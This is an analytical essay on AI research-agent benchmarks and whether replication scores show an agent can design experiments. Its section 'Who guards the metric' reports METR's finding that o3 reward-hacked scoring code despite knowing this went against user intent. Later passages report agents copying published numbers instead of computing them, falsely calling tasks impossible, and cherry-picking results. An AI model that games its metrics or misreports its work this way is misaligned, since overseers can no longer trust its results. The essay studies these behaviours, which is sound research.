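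MLE-bench scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark leaves the validation split to the agent, but people write the agent's scaffold. Human developers chose the cross-validation in AIDE and the three-way split in AIRA2. A model may therefore earn a high medal rate without designing any of the validation itself, and the leaderboard doesn't record who designed it.

### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench has seven environments. Each is a small machine-learning research problem with a scoring function (a program that turns the agent's work into a number) and a reference solution for comparison. In one, the agent has to write a faster kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor). In others, it has to speed up a program that trains language models, build a language model from a restricted set of operations, or write a scaffold that helps a model solve programming-contest problems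 in Rust.

The agent can see the scoring function, so it doesn't have to guess how the graders will measure its work. Much of the remaining difficulty is deciding what to try. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of eight research problems, offers some evidence that this ability is worth measuring separately. It criticises existing benchmarks for focusing on engineering and performance, and adds a measure of how varied an agent's attempts are. Agents that explored more broadly got better results, though the variety helped them find a method rather than a better question.

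Even with the scoring function fixed, somebody has to decide what score is good enough. Human experts who attempted RE-Bench were told to get the best score they could in eight hours, with no target. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) needed a pass mark because it estimates how long a task can be before AI systems usually fail at it. For six RE-Bench tasks, it used the average score of the people who had worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be somewhat too high as a measure of unaided human work. An agent that scored just under the average would fail, even though its RE-Bench score would be close to a human expert's. The agent has no part in setting the pass mark, which people chose after they had designed the tasks and run the human tests.

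### Who guards the metric

A scoring function is a proxy for what its builders want. The builders of the kernel task want a faster program that still gives correct answers, so the scoring function measures the program's running time and checks its output. An agent can improve its score by writing a faster program or by interfering with the measurement. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models had begun to interfere with the measurement. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring code or the task's setup instead of solving the problem.

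Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually tried to cheat in every run. It did so in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, another collection of METR's tasks, and METR found the behaviour more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs. The most obvious explanation is that the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea of cheating. METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the scaffolds differed.

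The ratio of 43 probably overstates the difference, because METR searched RE-Bench more thoroughly. Its staff looked at suspiciously high scores, found three groups of tasks with cheating, and read every run in those groups. They found many failed attempts to cheat that they would have missed by checking scores alone. On HCAST, where most scores can't be suspiciously high, they relied on another language model to flag runs for human review. When METR tried both methods on some RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model, both found the same two cases of cheating, but the check for high scores missed two others and the language model missed one.

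METR's follow-up questions suggest that o3 understood the task, at least in some cases. After the model had planned one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried them. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, and METR knew of only one case in which a person had done anything similar.

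Some runs were hard to classify. In the task with restricted operations, models often used forbidden ones and got high scores. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count. In the Rust task, o3 often searched its files for answers that weren't there. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it's unclear whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating.

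METR sets the metric in RE-Bench, but it also has to keep checking that the metric measures the right thing. It reads runs and excludes any successful exploits it finds from the scores it reports. In an ordinary experiment, researchers do this checking themselves. If a researcher's program suddenly appears to run a thousand times faster, she should first suspect that the timer is wrong. An agent that checked its results this way on RE-Bench would score no higher than one that simply wrote a good program, and the agents whose results most needed checking had exploited the metric deliberately.

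The figures describe a model from 2025, and current models may cheat more or less often. Cheating also makes low scores ambiguous, because if METR throws out a run in which the model exploited the scorer, the model might still have been able to solve the problem honestly.

### The four benchmarks and the five decisions

In the table below, "fixed" means that people made the decision before the agent began, "partly open" means that the agent decides within limits, and "open" means that it has a largely free choice. The last row covers the choice of method. This isn't one of the five decisions, but it is where MLE-bench and RE-Bench give the agent the most freedom. In these markings, the agent includes its scaffold, so the scaffold's developers may have made some of the decisions marked "open".

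| Decision | CORE-Bench | PaperBench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fixed | Fixed | Partly open: the problem is set, but the agent guesses which changes will raise the score | Partly open: as in MLE-bench |
| Datasets | Fixed | Fixed | Partly open: the test data are set, but the agent chooses its validation split | Partly open: the scoring is set, but the agent can decide how to use training data where a task involves training |
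| Metrics | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: the competition's metric | Fixed: the scoring function |
| Baselines | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: the human leaderboard | Fixed: the reference solution and the human experts' scores |
| Success criteria | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: the medal thresholds | Fixed: whoever uses the scores sets any pass mark |
| Choice of method | Fixed: the authors' code | Partly open: the paper sets the method, but the agent decides how to program it | Open, including which attempt to submit | Open, within each task's rules |

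## Three views of what a high score shows

The people who built these benchmarks know that they fixed most of the design, and some write about it openly. People disagree about how much a high score still shows. On the stepping-stone view, replication is an early stage of research, and an agent that does it well will probably do well at the later stages too. On the execution-only view, a high score shows that an agent can carry out an experiment, but not that it could have designed one. On the component view, fixing the design is a good way to measure one part of research, and the other parts need their own tests. People often hold more than one of these views, and *MLE-bench* has a passage supporting each.

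### Replication as a step towards research

Siegel and colleagues see reproduction as part of new research as well as preparation for it. A new method usually has to beat older ones, and researchers have to get the older ones running to make the comparison. In the made-up study of forgetting, nobody could test method A against method B without a working copy of B. When Siegel and colleagues wrote, other researchers had begun to claim that language models could automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. Siegel and colleagues' argument is partly a caution against such claims, since an agent that can't get B to run can't do the study.

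*PaperBench* and *MLE-bench* go further and draw conclusions from high scores. Starace and colleagues write that a model with a high PaperBench score would have a "non-trivial capacity" for open-ended machine-learning research, because replicating a recent paper from scratch takes autonomy and expertise. *MLE-bench* states a similar belief that a model able to solve a large fraction of its competitions can probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The competitions are substantial, since some are open research problems and the 75 together awarded almost $2 million in prizes. Both claims are modest, though, because a non-trivial capacity may still be small, and a model that can carry out an open-ended task may not be able to decide what the task should be.

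In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 20 astrophysics papers, and the best model averaged only about 20%. They believe that faithful, correct replication of existing research is "likely predictive" of how reliable an agent will be in real research. New research has no published number to check the agent's result against, so a researcher needs some other reason to trust the agent, and a record of following complicated methods correctly is a good one. Chemists test new instruments on samples of known composition for much the same reason.

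That is a strong argument about reliability. But a chemist with an accurate instrument still has to decide which samples to collect, and an agent can be perfectly reliable in a project where a person makes all five decisions. The claim is also untested, and testing it would require comparing replication scores with scores from real research.

### Scores as evidence of execution only

The limitations listed in *MLE-bench* support the execution-only view. Its competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean and well-documented data, and a metric to optimise. Real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement, and "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the ...". The benchmark does cover execution tasks, which according to the OpenAI team include preparing large datasets, managing long training runs, and debugging models that perform poorly.

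People who study the automation of AI research often divide the work roughly into engineering and what they call research taste. Taste is the judgement used to make decisions with no obvious right answer, such as which problem is worth a year's work or which of ten experiments to run first.

One argument for the importance of taste is that computing is expensive, so a team can run only a limited number of experiments. Suppose a team has enough hardware for 20 large training runs a month. If one run in ten teaches it something useful, it learns two things a month. If it chooses better and one run in four is useful, it learns five. Writing the code ten times faster changes neither number once the hardware is fully booked. Agents that excel at engineering would therefore speed up research only until the hardware ran short. Further progress would then depend on choosing better runs, which a replication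 score doesn't measure.

This argument shows that taste is valuable, but not that engineering stops mattering, because good engineering can let the same hardware run more experiments. If an agent doubles the speed of the training code, the team can do 40 runs a month instead of 20 on the same machines, and it learns twice as much with no improvement in taste.

The 2024 tests of MLE-bench include a small example of agents lacking judgement. GPT-4o, in the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 8.7% of attempts with one graphics processor and 10.2% with two, a difference well within the margin of error. The OpenAI team read several logs from the runs with two processors and found no attempt to use the second one. Agents also rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run. An engineer would normally check what hardware she had before deciding what to train. The models are old, and newer ones may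 well do this, but the team could not have found the problem from the medal rate alone.

Taken literally, "execution only" fits CORE-Bench almost perfectly but is too strong for MLE-bench and RE-Bench, where the agent comes up with small hypotheses of its own.

### A fixed design as sound measurement

People who hold the component view accept that these benchmarks leave out most of the design, but don't consider this a fault. If an agent chooses its own hypothesis, writes the code and gets a meaningless result, a grader can't easily tell whether the hypothesis or the code was bad. When the benchmark supplies the hypothesis, data and metric, a failure points to the code. Supplying the design is therefore one way to follow Bean and colleagues' advice to measure each part separately.

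Giving every agent the same experiments also makes grading possible. Starace and colleagues divided their rubrics until an expert who knew the paper could check any leaf in under 15 minutes, but grading one attempt by hand still took tens of hours, on top of the weeks it took to write the rubric. If every agent chose its own experiment, every attempt would need a new rubric, and agents' scores would no longer be on the same scale.

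Agents are also hard to compare with people unless both attempt the same problems. *MLE-bench* notes that o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals across the 75 competitions, while Kaggle requires five for its title of Grandmaster. The comparison is still rough, because the agents had newer tools and slightly different data, and the OpenAI team cautions that some of the competitions never awarded medals.

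The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* applies the component view to science in general. (LLM is short for large language model.) The project gives agents three separate roles:

- a replicator, who tests whether published results hold up
- a peer reviewer, who looks for strengths and weaknesses in finished research and estimates whether it would replicate
- a discovery scientist, who proposes new questions, designs studies and interprets the findings

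Each role covers four stages of research: design, conduct, analysis and interpretation. This division is more careful than one between "execution" and "everything else", because even a replicator has to design something. ReplicatorBench, the first benchmark from the project, uses studies from the social and behavioural sciences. The agent has to preregister its plan, committing to it before running the analysis, and then follow it. "Replication" means more here than in PaperBench, since it can include testing the original claim on new data.

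The Center for Open Science is now building a benchmark of robustness, which tests how agents handle data that researchers could reasonably analyse in several ways. The benchmarks for the reviewer and the discovery scientist are still plans. The lack of finished tests for these other components is the main practical weakness of the component view. A replication score may measure one component well, but people who want to know about research ability will rely on it until good tests of the others exist.

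### Necessity, sufficiency and correlation

The argument is often confusing because people run together three different claims about replication and research.

| Claim | What it means | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Replication is necessary for research | Every agent that can do research can also replicate | An agent that can't replicate can't do research |
| Replication is sufficient for research | Every agent that can replicate can also do research | An agent that replicates well can do research |
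| Replication and research are correlated | Models that replicate better tend to do research better | A higher replication score is a reason to expect better research |

Siegel and colleagues claim necessity. Ye and colleagues use the word "predictive", which is closer to a claim of correlation. None of the four benchmarks' builders claims sufficiency, although readers sometimes reason as if it were true.

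Whether an agent needs to be able to reproduce papers to do research depends on how the work is organised. A professor who hasn't installed a software library in ten years may still design excellent experiments, because her students run them. An agent could likewise design studies without this ability if people or other agents ran the experiments, though it would probably need it to do a whole computational study alone.

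The correlation claim can be true even if the other two are false, and even a very strong correlation doesn't show that any model is good at research. The figures below are made up. The last column is the share of open research questions for which a model designs an experiment that experts consider sound.

| Model | Replication score | Sound designs |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 2% |
| Q | 40% | 5% |
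| R | 60% | 9% |
| S | 80% | 12% |
| T | 95% | 15% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. Ranking the five models by replication score also ranks them correctly by design ability. But the best model still fails on 85% of the design questions, which no one could infer from its replication score of 95%.

The pattern can also fail to hold for a new model. Replication tasks with automatic graders are convenient to train on, so a developer might train a sixth model heavily on them. Suppose it scores 97% on replication but only 8% on design, where the line through the first five models predicts about 15%. A correlation across past models is a good guide to the next model only if developers keep producing models in roughly the same way.

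A real example from PaperBench shows that two closely related abilities can be only loosely correlated. Starace and colleagues compared o1's scores on the full benchmark with its scores on Code-Dev, which marks only the code. The correlation was 0.48, so the code score accounted for about 23% of the variation in the full score (0.48 squared). They also fitted a line:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

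For o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the fitted line predicts a replication score of 24.5%, close to the actual average of 24.4%. A fitted line always does well at the average, but with a correlation of 0.48, it predicts individual results poorly. These figures come from one model, so they don't show how the two scores compare across models. Still, writing a paper's code is much closer to replicating the paper than replicating it is to designing a new study. If code scores are only a rough guide to replication, whether replication scores are a good guide to study design needs to be checked.

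### How developers use the scores

Like PaperBench, *MLE-bench* proposes its score as a measure for AI companies' safety frameworks. The concern behind both proposals is that agents able to do machine-learning research could improve AI models faster than people can understand and control the results.

OpenAI was still using MLE-bench for this purpose in April 2026. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has a section on whether the model could speed up the development of AI itself. OpenAI calls this category AI Self-Improvement and relies on four evaluations for it, which don't include PaperBench.

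| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Make a described change to a large internal codebase, which hidden tests then check | GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of earlier models |
| MLE-bench | Win at least a bronze medal in each of 30 competitions chosen from the 75 | GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days | GPT-5.5 best, with a median score of 50.5% |
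| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain the causes of 20 past problems, each of which took a team at OpenAI over a day to solve | Best score 5.8%, by the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex |

OpenAI sets its "High" threshold in this category at the level of a strong mid-career research engineer, and says the results rule out performance at that level. (OpenAI's sentence names GPT-5.4 Thinking, apparently left over from an earlier card.) In the later card for the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports that none of them reaches the threshold either.

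All four evaluations test execution, since people have already chosen the problem and decided what counts as solving it. That suits a threshold defined by an engineer's job better than it would one defined by a research leader's. OpenAI reasonably defends the debugging test on the grounds that bugs waste computing power and delay the testing of hypotheses.

Ruling out a dangerous ability also requires less than showing that a model has it. A model that lacks a skill necessary for the ability lacks the ability, whether or not that skill would be sufficient for it. But the low score has to reflect the model's limits and not poor elicitation (testers' efforts to bring out a model's best performance). The tasks also have to be ones that somebody at the threshold could do, which is doubtful for OpenAI-Proof Q&A. Its problems delayed whole teams for more than a day, so a single mid-career engineer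 might fail most of them too.

The argument from necessity weakens as scores rise. Once a model wins medals in most of the competitions, its MLE-bench score can no longer help rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer would then have to judge whether the high score shows that it has, and the answer would depend on which of the three views the developer held.

### Predictions for agents that design their own experiments

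The views make different predictions about what happens when an agent has to make the five decisions itself.

| | Stepping-stone view | Execution-only view | Component view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with higher replication scores | Do better research overall | Finish more experiments, but choose them no better | May or may not do better research, so somebody has to test it |
| Typical failure | Code that crashes or an experiment that runs out of time | A working experiment that can't answer the question | Varies from model to model |
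| Effect of replacing the agent's design with an expert's | Small improvement | Large improvement | An improvement whose size shows how weak the agent's own designs are |

The last row suggests the most direct test. Researchers could give an agent the same question twice, once with a human design and once without, and ask experts to grade both results without knowing which is which. The experts would have to grade how much they learned from each experiment, not just whether it ran, because otherwise an agent that always chose an easy, pointless experiment would score very well. Shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result, come fairly close to this test.

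The component view is compatible with almost any outcome, so it is hard to refute but not very informative. It would be hard to defend if separate tests of replication, reviewing and discovery always ranked models in the same order and their scores rose at the same rate. One test would then be enough, and the stepping-stone view would be right in practice even if replication and design were different abilities.

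### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how much design a replication involves. No paper specifies everything, so an agent that writes the code from scratch has to fill gaps, and supporters of the stepping-stone view can count this as practice in design. Supporters of the execution-only view can reply that PaperBench excluded the papers with the largest gaps and filled gaps in others with an addendum. The amount of design may well differ between benchmarks, since CORE-Bench gives the agent the finished code, while ReplicatorBench requires it to write a plan.

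The views also differ on whether skill at executing experiments transfers to designing them. It might, because someone who has seen many experiments fail learns which ones are likely to work and which results to distrust. But a researcher learns this partly from the consequences of her own choices, such as when a reviewer points out that she never tuned the baseline. An agent that has only received finished designs has had less opportunity to learn it.

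The remaining question is whether agents can set success criteria. METR could catch o3 exploiting scoring functions because METR knew what those functions were supposed to measure. An agent that writes its own criteria doesn't need to cheat, because it can choose a test that its result already passes, just as a researcher could compare method A only with an untuned method B.

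## How much design work replication still requires

Falck, Sabri and colleagues argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) that replication is close to original research because an agent has to fill the gaps in the published paper. In their view, a paper compresses the research behind it and loses information, so the agent has to guess what the researchers did, try it, and revise the guess if the results look wrong. They call this "hypothesis-driven exploration" and consider it similar to what open-ended research requires. They add that many human researchers learn to replicate other people's results before they produce their own.

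How far this supports the stepping-stone view depends on what the papers leave out.

### Missing details and open choices

Suppose the made-up paper on fine-tuning doesn't give method A's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The original experiment used a particular value, so there is a right answer even though the paper omits it. An agent can try 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 and see which gives the net fall in accuracy of about 2 points that the paper reports. This takes some skill, since the agent has to pick sensible values and recognise a bad one. PaperBench's addendum supplies some details like this.

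Suppose the paper never explains why it measures forgetting by the net fall in accuracy rather than by the share of once-correct answers lost. The notes and code behind the paper would show which metric was used, but not which one better captures the harm that forgetting does to the assistant's users.

Replication can test whether an agent fills in a missing detail correctly, because a good guess brings its result closer to the original. It can't test how well an agent makes an open choice, such as which metric to use. An agent that copies the paper's metric will match the paper whether or not it has thought about harm. If an agent considers harm and switches to the other metric, it will find that B wins, and a grader checking for agreement with the paper would probably mark it down.

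The same setting can involve both a missing detail and an open choice. For method B's learning rate, the missing detail is the value used in the original experiment, and the open choice is the value that would have made the comparison with method A fair. A faithful replication does not try to settle the open choice.

### Replica and the one-hour limit

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, they remove one results figure from a paper, and the agent has to run the experiment and recreate the figure within 60 minutes, using a seventh of one GPU. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

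Many of the original experiments are far too large for these limits, so the instructions ask for the most faithful smaller version. The agent may have to choose a smaller dataset, a simpler problem or fewer runs, and decide whether the reduced experiment still tests the paper's claim. The original researchers never had to make these choices, so they remain open. Falck and colleagues showed some results to original researchers from four of the papers, whose comments included "nice and clever toy task design" and "the problem selected is probably too easy". Both comments are about design and can't be checked against any number in the original papers.

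Replica therefore requires agents to use some design judgement, but mostly because of the time limit, not gaps in the papers. An agent with enough time and hardware could run the experiment at its original size. Because a smaller experiment may give different numbers, a language model grades each attempt against an automatically generated rubric, which includes how well the experiment tests the claim.

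Falck and colleagues used these tasks to train an agent called Faraday with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score. Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and can delegate programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the much larger GPT-5.5. At each training step, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The judge scored every attempt three times and estimated which actions deserved most of the credit.

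After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The test figure is more informative because Faraday had practised on the training tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. Codex used GPT-5.5 both alone and under Faraday's direction, so Faraday's lead over it must come from how Faraday directed the work.

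Some of the differences look like better scientific judgement. For a figure showing how more training data improves models that predict the forces between atoms, Faraday trained five models at each data size and reported how much they varied, while the best Codex attempt trained one and reported no uncertainty. In another task, a neural network had to learn a rhythm. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding agent started to build the network's behaviour by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Codex on its own steered the network towards the desired output and then chose a favourable point in the training run to report.

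These examples aren't typical, because Falck and colleagues picked them from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest. Faraday had also trained on scores from the same type of judge that compared it with its rivals. Human experts looked at 41 attempts that the judge strongly favoured and preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them. This is decent support for the judge on those attempts but, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on average.

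Falck and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers beyond replication. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two variations on each of ten papers, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim. None of these experiments had published results. The judge scored Faraday above Codex on 19 of the 20 variations, and they conclude that Faraday innovates better "in a weak sense". They warn that nobody had checked the judge against human opinion on tasks like these.

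A more basic problem with calling this innovation is that Claude had chosen the new dataset or claim before Faraday started, so Faraday was again carrying out an experiment it hadn't proposed. The result is some evidence that skill in replication carries over to experiments with no known answer, but not that Faraday could have decided which experiments to do. In a further test, Faraday had more time and hardware for eight larger replication tasks and beat Claude on five, but those tasks also started from published figures.

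### Removing code one function at a time

If writing more of a paper's code requires more design, an agent's success should depend on how much of the code is missing. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of missing code in *From Reproduction to Replication*. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. They picked 85 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) from this code. The functions average 26 lines, and the experiments fail without them.

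For each task, Kim and colleagues delete the contents of one to five functions. The agent receives the rest of the code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It has to rewrite the missing functions, run the experiment and report the results. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

| Model | One function removed | Two functions removed | First column squared |
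|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions removed, most models almost never passed. Kim and colleagues take this steep fall as a sign of how much harder replication is than reproduction. Replication is harder in practice, but the fall doesn't show that it needs a different ability. An agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time if its successes were independent, and five right only 0.6% of the time. All four models did worse than this calculation predicts for two functions, but with 94 tasks, chance could easily explain the difference for every model except perhaps GPT-4o mini.

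Another of their experiments compared agents with and without access to the paper. With one function removed, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, since it could often infer what the function did from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more as more functions were removed, and without it GPT-4o failed every task once four were missing. Whether the agents used the code or the paper, they were drawing on decisions that the original researchers had already made.

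These models are old, and current ones would surely score much higher, so the benchmark's design matters more here than the scores. Kim and colleagues made every gap in AutoExperiment by deleting a working answer, so each gap is a missing detail.

### Errors of method and errors of coding

In astrophysics, Ye and colleagues looked closely at how replications go wrong. They drew 111 tasks from 20 papers, and most of the tasks were written by one of the paper's authors. In an easy task, the agent has to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions. In one of the hardest, it has to write a program that calculates gravitational forces in a simulated universe, which would take a human expert several weeks. The agent has six hours for each paper and submits numbers that must fall within a tolerance the authors set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 22%, and the other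 six models scored between 14% and 19%.

Some agents gave up too early. OpenAI's o3 typically stopped after five minutes, and agents often wrongly claimed that a task was impossible. For the runs that continued, Ye and colleagues distinguish technical failures from conceptual ones. In a technical failure, the agent has a sound plan but can't carry it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, couldn't write a program that processed a large set of simulation data within the time and memory limits.

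Conceptual failures are errors of method, and the code often runs without an error message. One paper separates the light from gas in galaxies into a narrow and a broad component to study the gas that produces the broad one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this separation in the first task. In the next task, it wrote new code that fitted only one component, and it recorded the broad component as absent although it hadn't looked for it. Its final calculation then mixed values from the two tasks. Ye and colleagues note that a non-expert might miss errors like this.

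The paper had already specified that the two components should be separated, and the task instructions repeated this, so the error was a failure to follow a method rather than to design one. The two kinds of failure are related, since a researcher who doesn't understand why the components matter will design bad experiments as well as bad replications. In another case, o3 compared several models using a different formula from the one in the paper. This was also a departure from the given method, because o3 hadn't been asked to choose one. Ye and colleagues say that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to design research projects.

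Their models date from 2025, but newer agents have similar trouble in other fields. Wu and colleagues collected 93 tasks in PaperBenchX, ranging from antennas to chemistry and robotics. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.7% for building the scientific model, 69.4% for executing it, and 52.8% for validation, which covers the final analysis and whether its numbers support the paper's claim. On a task about guiding light into a chip, it got full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. Across all ten agents, 304 attempts scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these counted as full reproductions.

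The difference between running an experiment and getting the science right also exists outside machine learning. Its size may depend on the field, since average scores ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in computational materials science. Agents on PaperBenchX have to make scientific choices that the paper leaves out, such as how finely to divide up a simulated device, but each task specifies the conditions to test, the quantities to measure and the evidence required. An expert has also completed every experiment in advance. The low scores show that current agents often get details wrong in unfamiliar sciences, but they are weak evidence of how agents would handle open choices.

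### Replication when the outcome is uncertain

All the benchmarks in this section so far treat the original result as correct or, in Replica, treat the paper's claim as something to support. In real replication, the researcher doesn't know whether the finding will hold and has to decide what would count as failure.

*REPRO-Bench* (2025) includes part of that decision. It uses 112 social science papers whose reproducibility others have already investigated and reported on. The agent receives the paper, its code and data, and a list of its major findings, then scores the paper from 1 to 4. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), 1 means that the major findings can't be reproduced and 4 means that they can be fully reproduced. The scores in between are for papers whose findings hold up but that have other problems, such as minor code errors.

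The best existing agent gave the right score to 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. REPRO-Agent, a new agent built for the benchmark, reached 36.6%. This result is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that always gave the most common of the four scores would be right on at least 25% of the papers, and possibly many more, without reading any of them. REPRO-Agent also submits a default score when its assessment fails, and some of those scores will be right by luck.

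The benchmark itself may partly explain the low scores. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, object that REPRO-Bench confuses whether an agent can run a study's code with whether the code works at all. They built their own benchmark from 54 papers, with 221 tasks. Most have results that came out identically in three manual runs, and ten are impossible because data or code is missing. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got 93.4% of all the tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%.

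Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, so they can conclude that a reproduction has failed, at least when something is plainly missing. But when Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% of the impossible tasks and Codex 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. Over three runs of the ten tasks, Claude Code made 11 mistakes and Codex made three, so the comparison between them is uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also copied values that it should have calculated when Ye and colleagues left the results in the astrophysics papers, which raised its score from 19% to 46%.

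Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the instructions could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirms the published result. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has to judge whether a finding holds, and a benchmark that rewards agreement with the paper would not detect it.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the design to the agent, which has to commit to its plan in advance. When the replication uses new data, the aim is no longer to reproduce the original numbers, so the plan has to state what result would count as a successful replication. Suppose a study found that a tutoring programme raised exam scores by 8 points, and a replication with new pupils finds a rise of 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5. The finding holds if the criterion is a rise clearly above zero, but not if the new interval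 has to include the original 8 points. Researchers use both criteria, so an agent that chose between them after seeing the data could choose its verdict.

The next table shows how far Replica and these two benchmarks reopen the five decisions, using the same terms as before.

| Decision | Replica | REPRO-Bench | ReplicatorBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Fixed: the claim behind the figure | Fixed: the list of major findings | Fixed: the original claim |
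| Datasets | Partly open: the agent may use less or simpler data | Fixed: the authors' data | Partly open where the replication uses new data |
| Metrics | Mostly fixed by the original figure | Fixed by the authors' code | Mostly fixed by the original claim |
| Baselines | Partly open: the agent may have to leave some out | Fixed by the authors' code | Mostly fixed by the original claim |
| Success criteria | Fixed: a rubric that the agent doesn't see | Partly open: the agent judges how serious a problem is, on a given scale | Partly open: the agent commits to a plan in advance |

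Committing to a plan stops an agent from changing its criteria later, but it doesn't make the criteria good. An agent could commit to a test so lenient that almost any data would pass. To catch this, graders could compare the plan with one that human researchers wrote for the same study, though a different but equally sound plan might lose marks. They could instead grade each plan's experimental design on its merits, but the original result would no longer help them.

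## What happens when agents make the design decisions

Several newer studies let the agent make some of the five decisions. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the research question of a published paper to test how well they plan an experiment. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) keeps a paper's datasets, metrics and baselines and has the agent develop a new method. In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists choose the research direction and the agent writes the follow-up paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the most freedom, because its shadow evaluations supply little more than the question behind an unpublished paper.

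| Decision | EXP-Bench | ResearchGym | Into the Unknown | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Partly open: the question and an outline of the method are set | Partly open: the problem is set, but the agent proposes the method | Partly open: the scientist sets the direction | Mostly open: the agent chooses which claims to test |
| Datasets | Partly open, with the paper's choices as the answer key | Fixed | Varies by task | Open |
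| Metrics | As for datasets | Fixed | Varies by task | Open |
| Baselines | As for datasets | Fixed | Varies by task | Mostly open: the question names some rival approaches |
| Success criteria | Fixed: the paper's design, code and conclusion | Fixed: beat the strongest baseline | Fixed: the scientist's conditions | Partly open: the agent decides what supports its claims, but the paper's authors grade the result |

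### Planning an experiment that already exists

Kon and colleagues made 461 tasks from 51 papers from two 2024 machine-learning conferences. The agent receives a question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code without the scripts for the relevant experiment. It has to plan the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. In the 2025 tests, it had 40 minutes per task.

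The design score is the share of design requirements, such as naming the right variables and constants, that the agent's plan meets. The implementation score is the share of required code components that the agent wrote correctly. The execution score measures how often the code ran and produced the expected output, though Kon and colleagues checked this for only some attempts.

| Model | Scaffold | Design | Implementation | Execution |
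|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | OpenHands | 18.4% | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 16.0% | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | OpenHands | 18.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | OpenHands | 20.6% | 26.2% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenHands | 6.8% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | IterativeAgent | 6.4% | 20.6% | 25.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | IterativeAgent | 0.1% | 10.0% | 18.1% |

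The best agent, o3-mini in OpenHands, got the design, code and conclusion all correct in 1.4% of tasks. When the code also had to run, that share fell to 0.5%.

A language model grades the plans against the design that Kon and colleagues extracted from the original paper and its code. The grade also depends on whether a plan is sound and complete, but the paper's choices are the standard. Kon and colleagues list irrelevant additions as a type of design failure, such as an extra neural network or settings that the original experiment didn't vary. Some additions are irrelevant, but retuning method B in the made-up study, which lost marks under the PaperBench rubric, would also be an addition. The design score therefore mostly measures whether an agent can work out the paper's design from a question and an outline.

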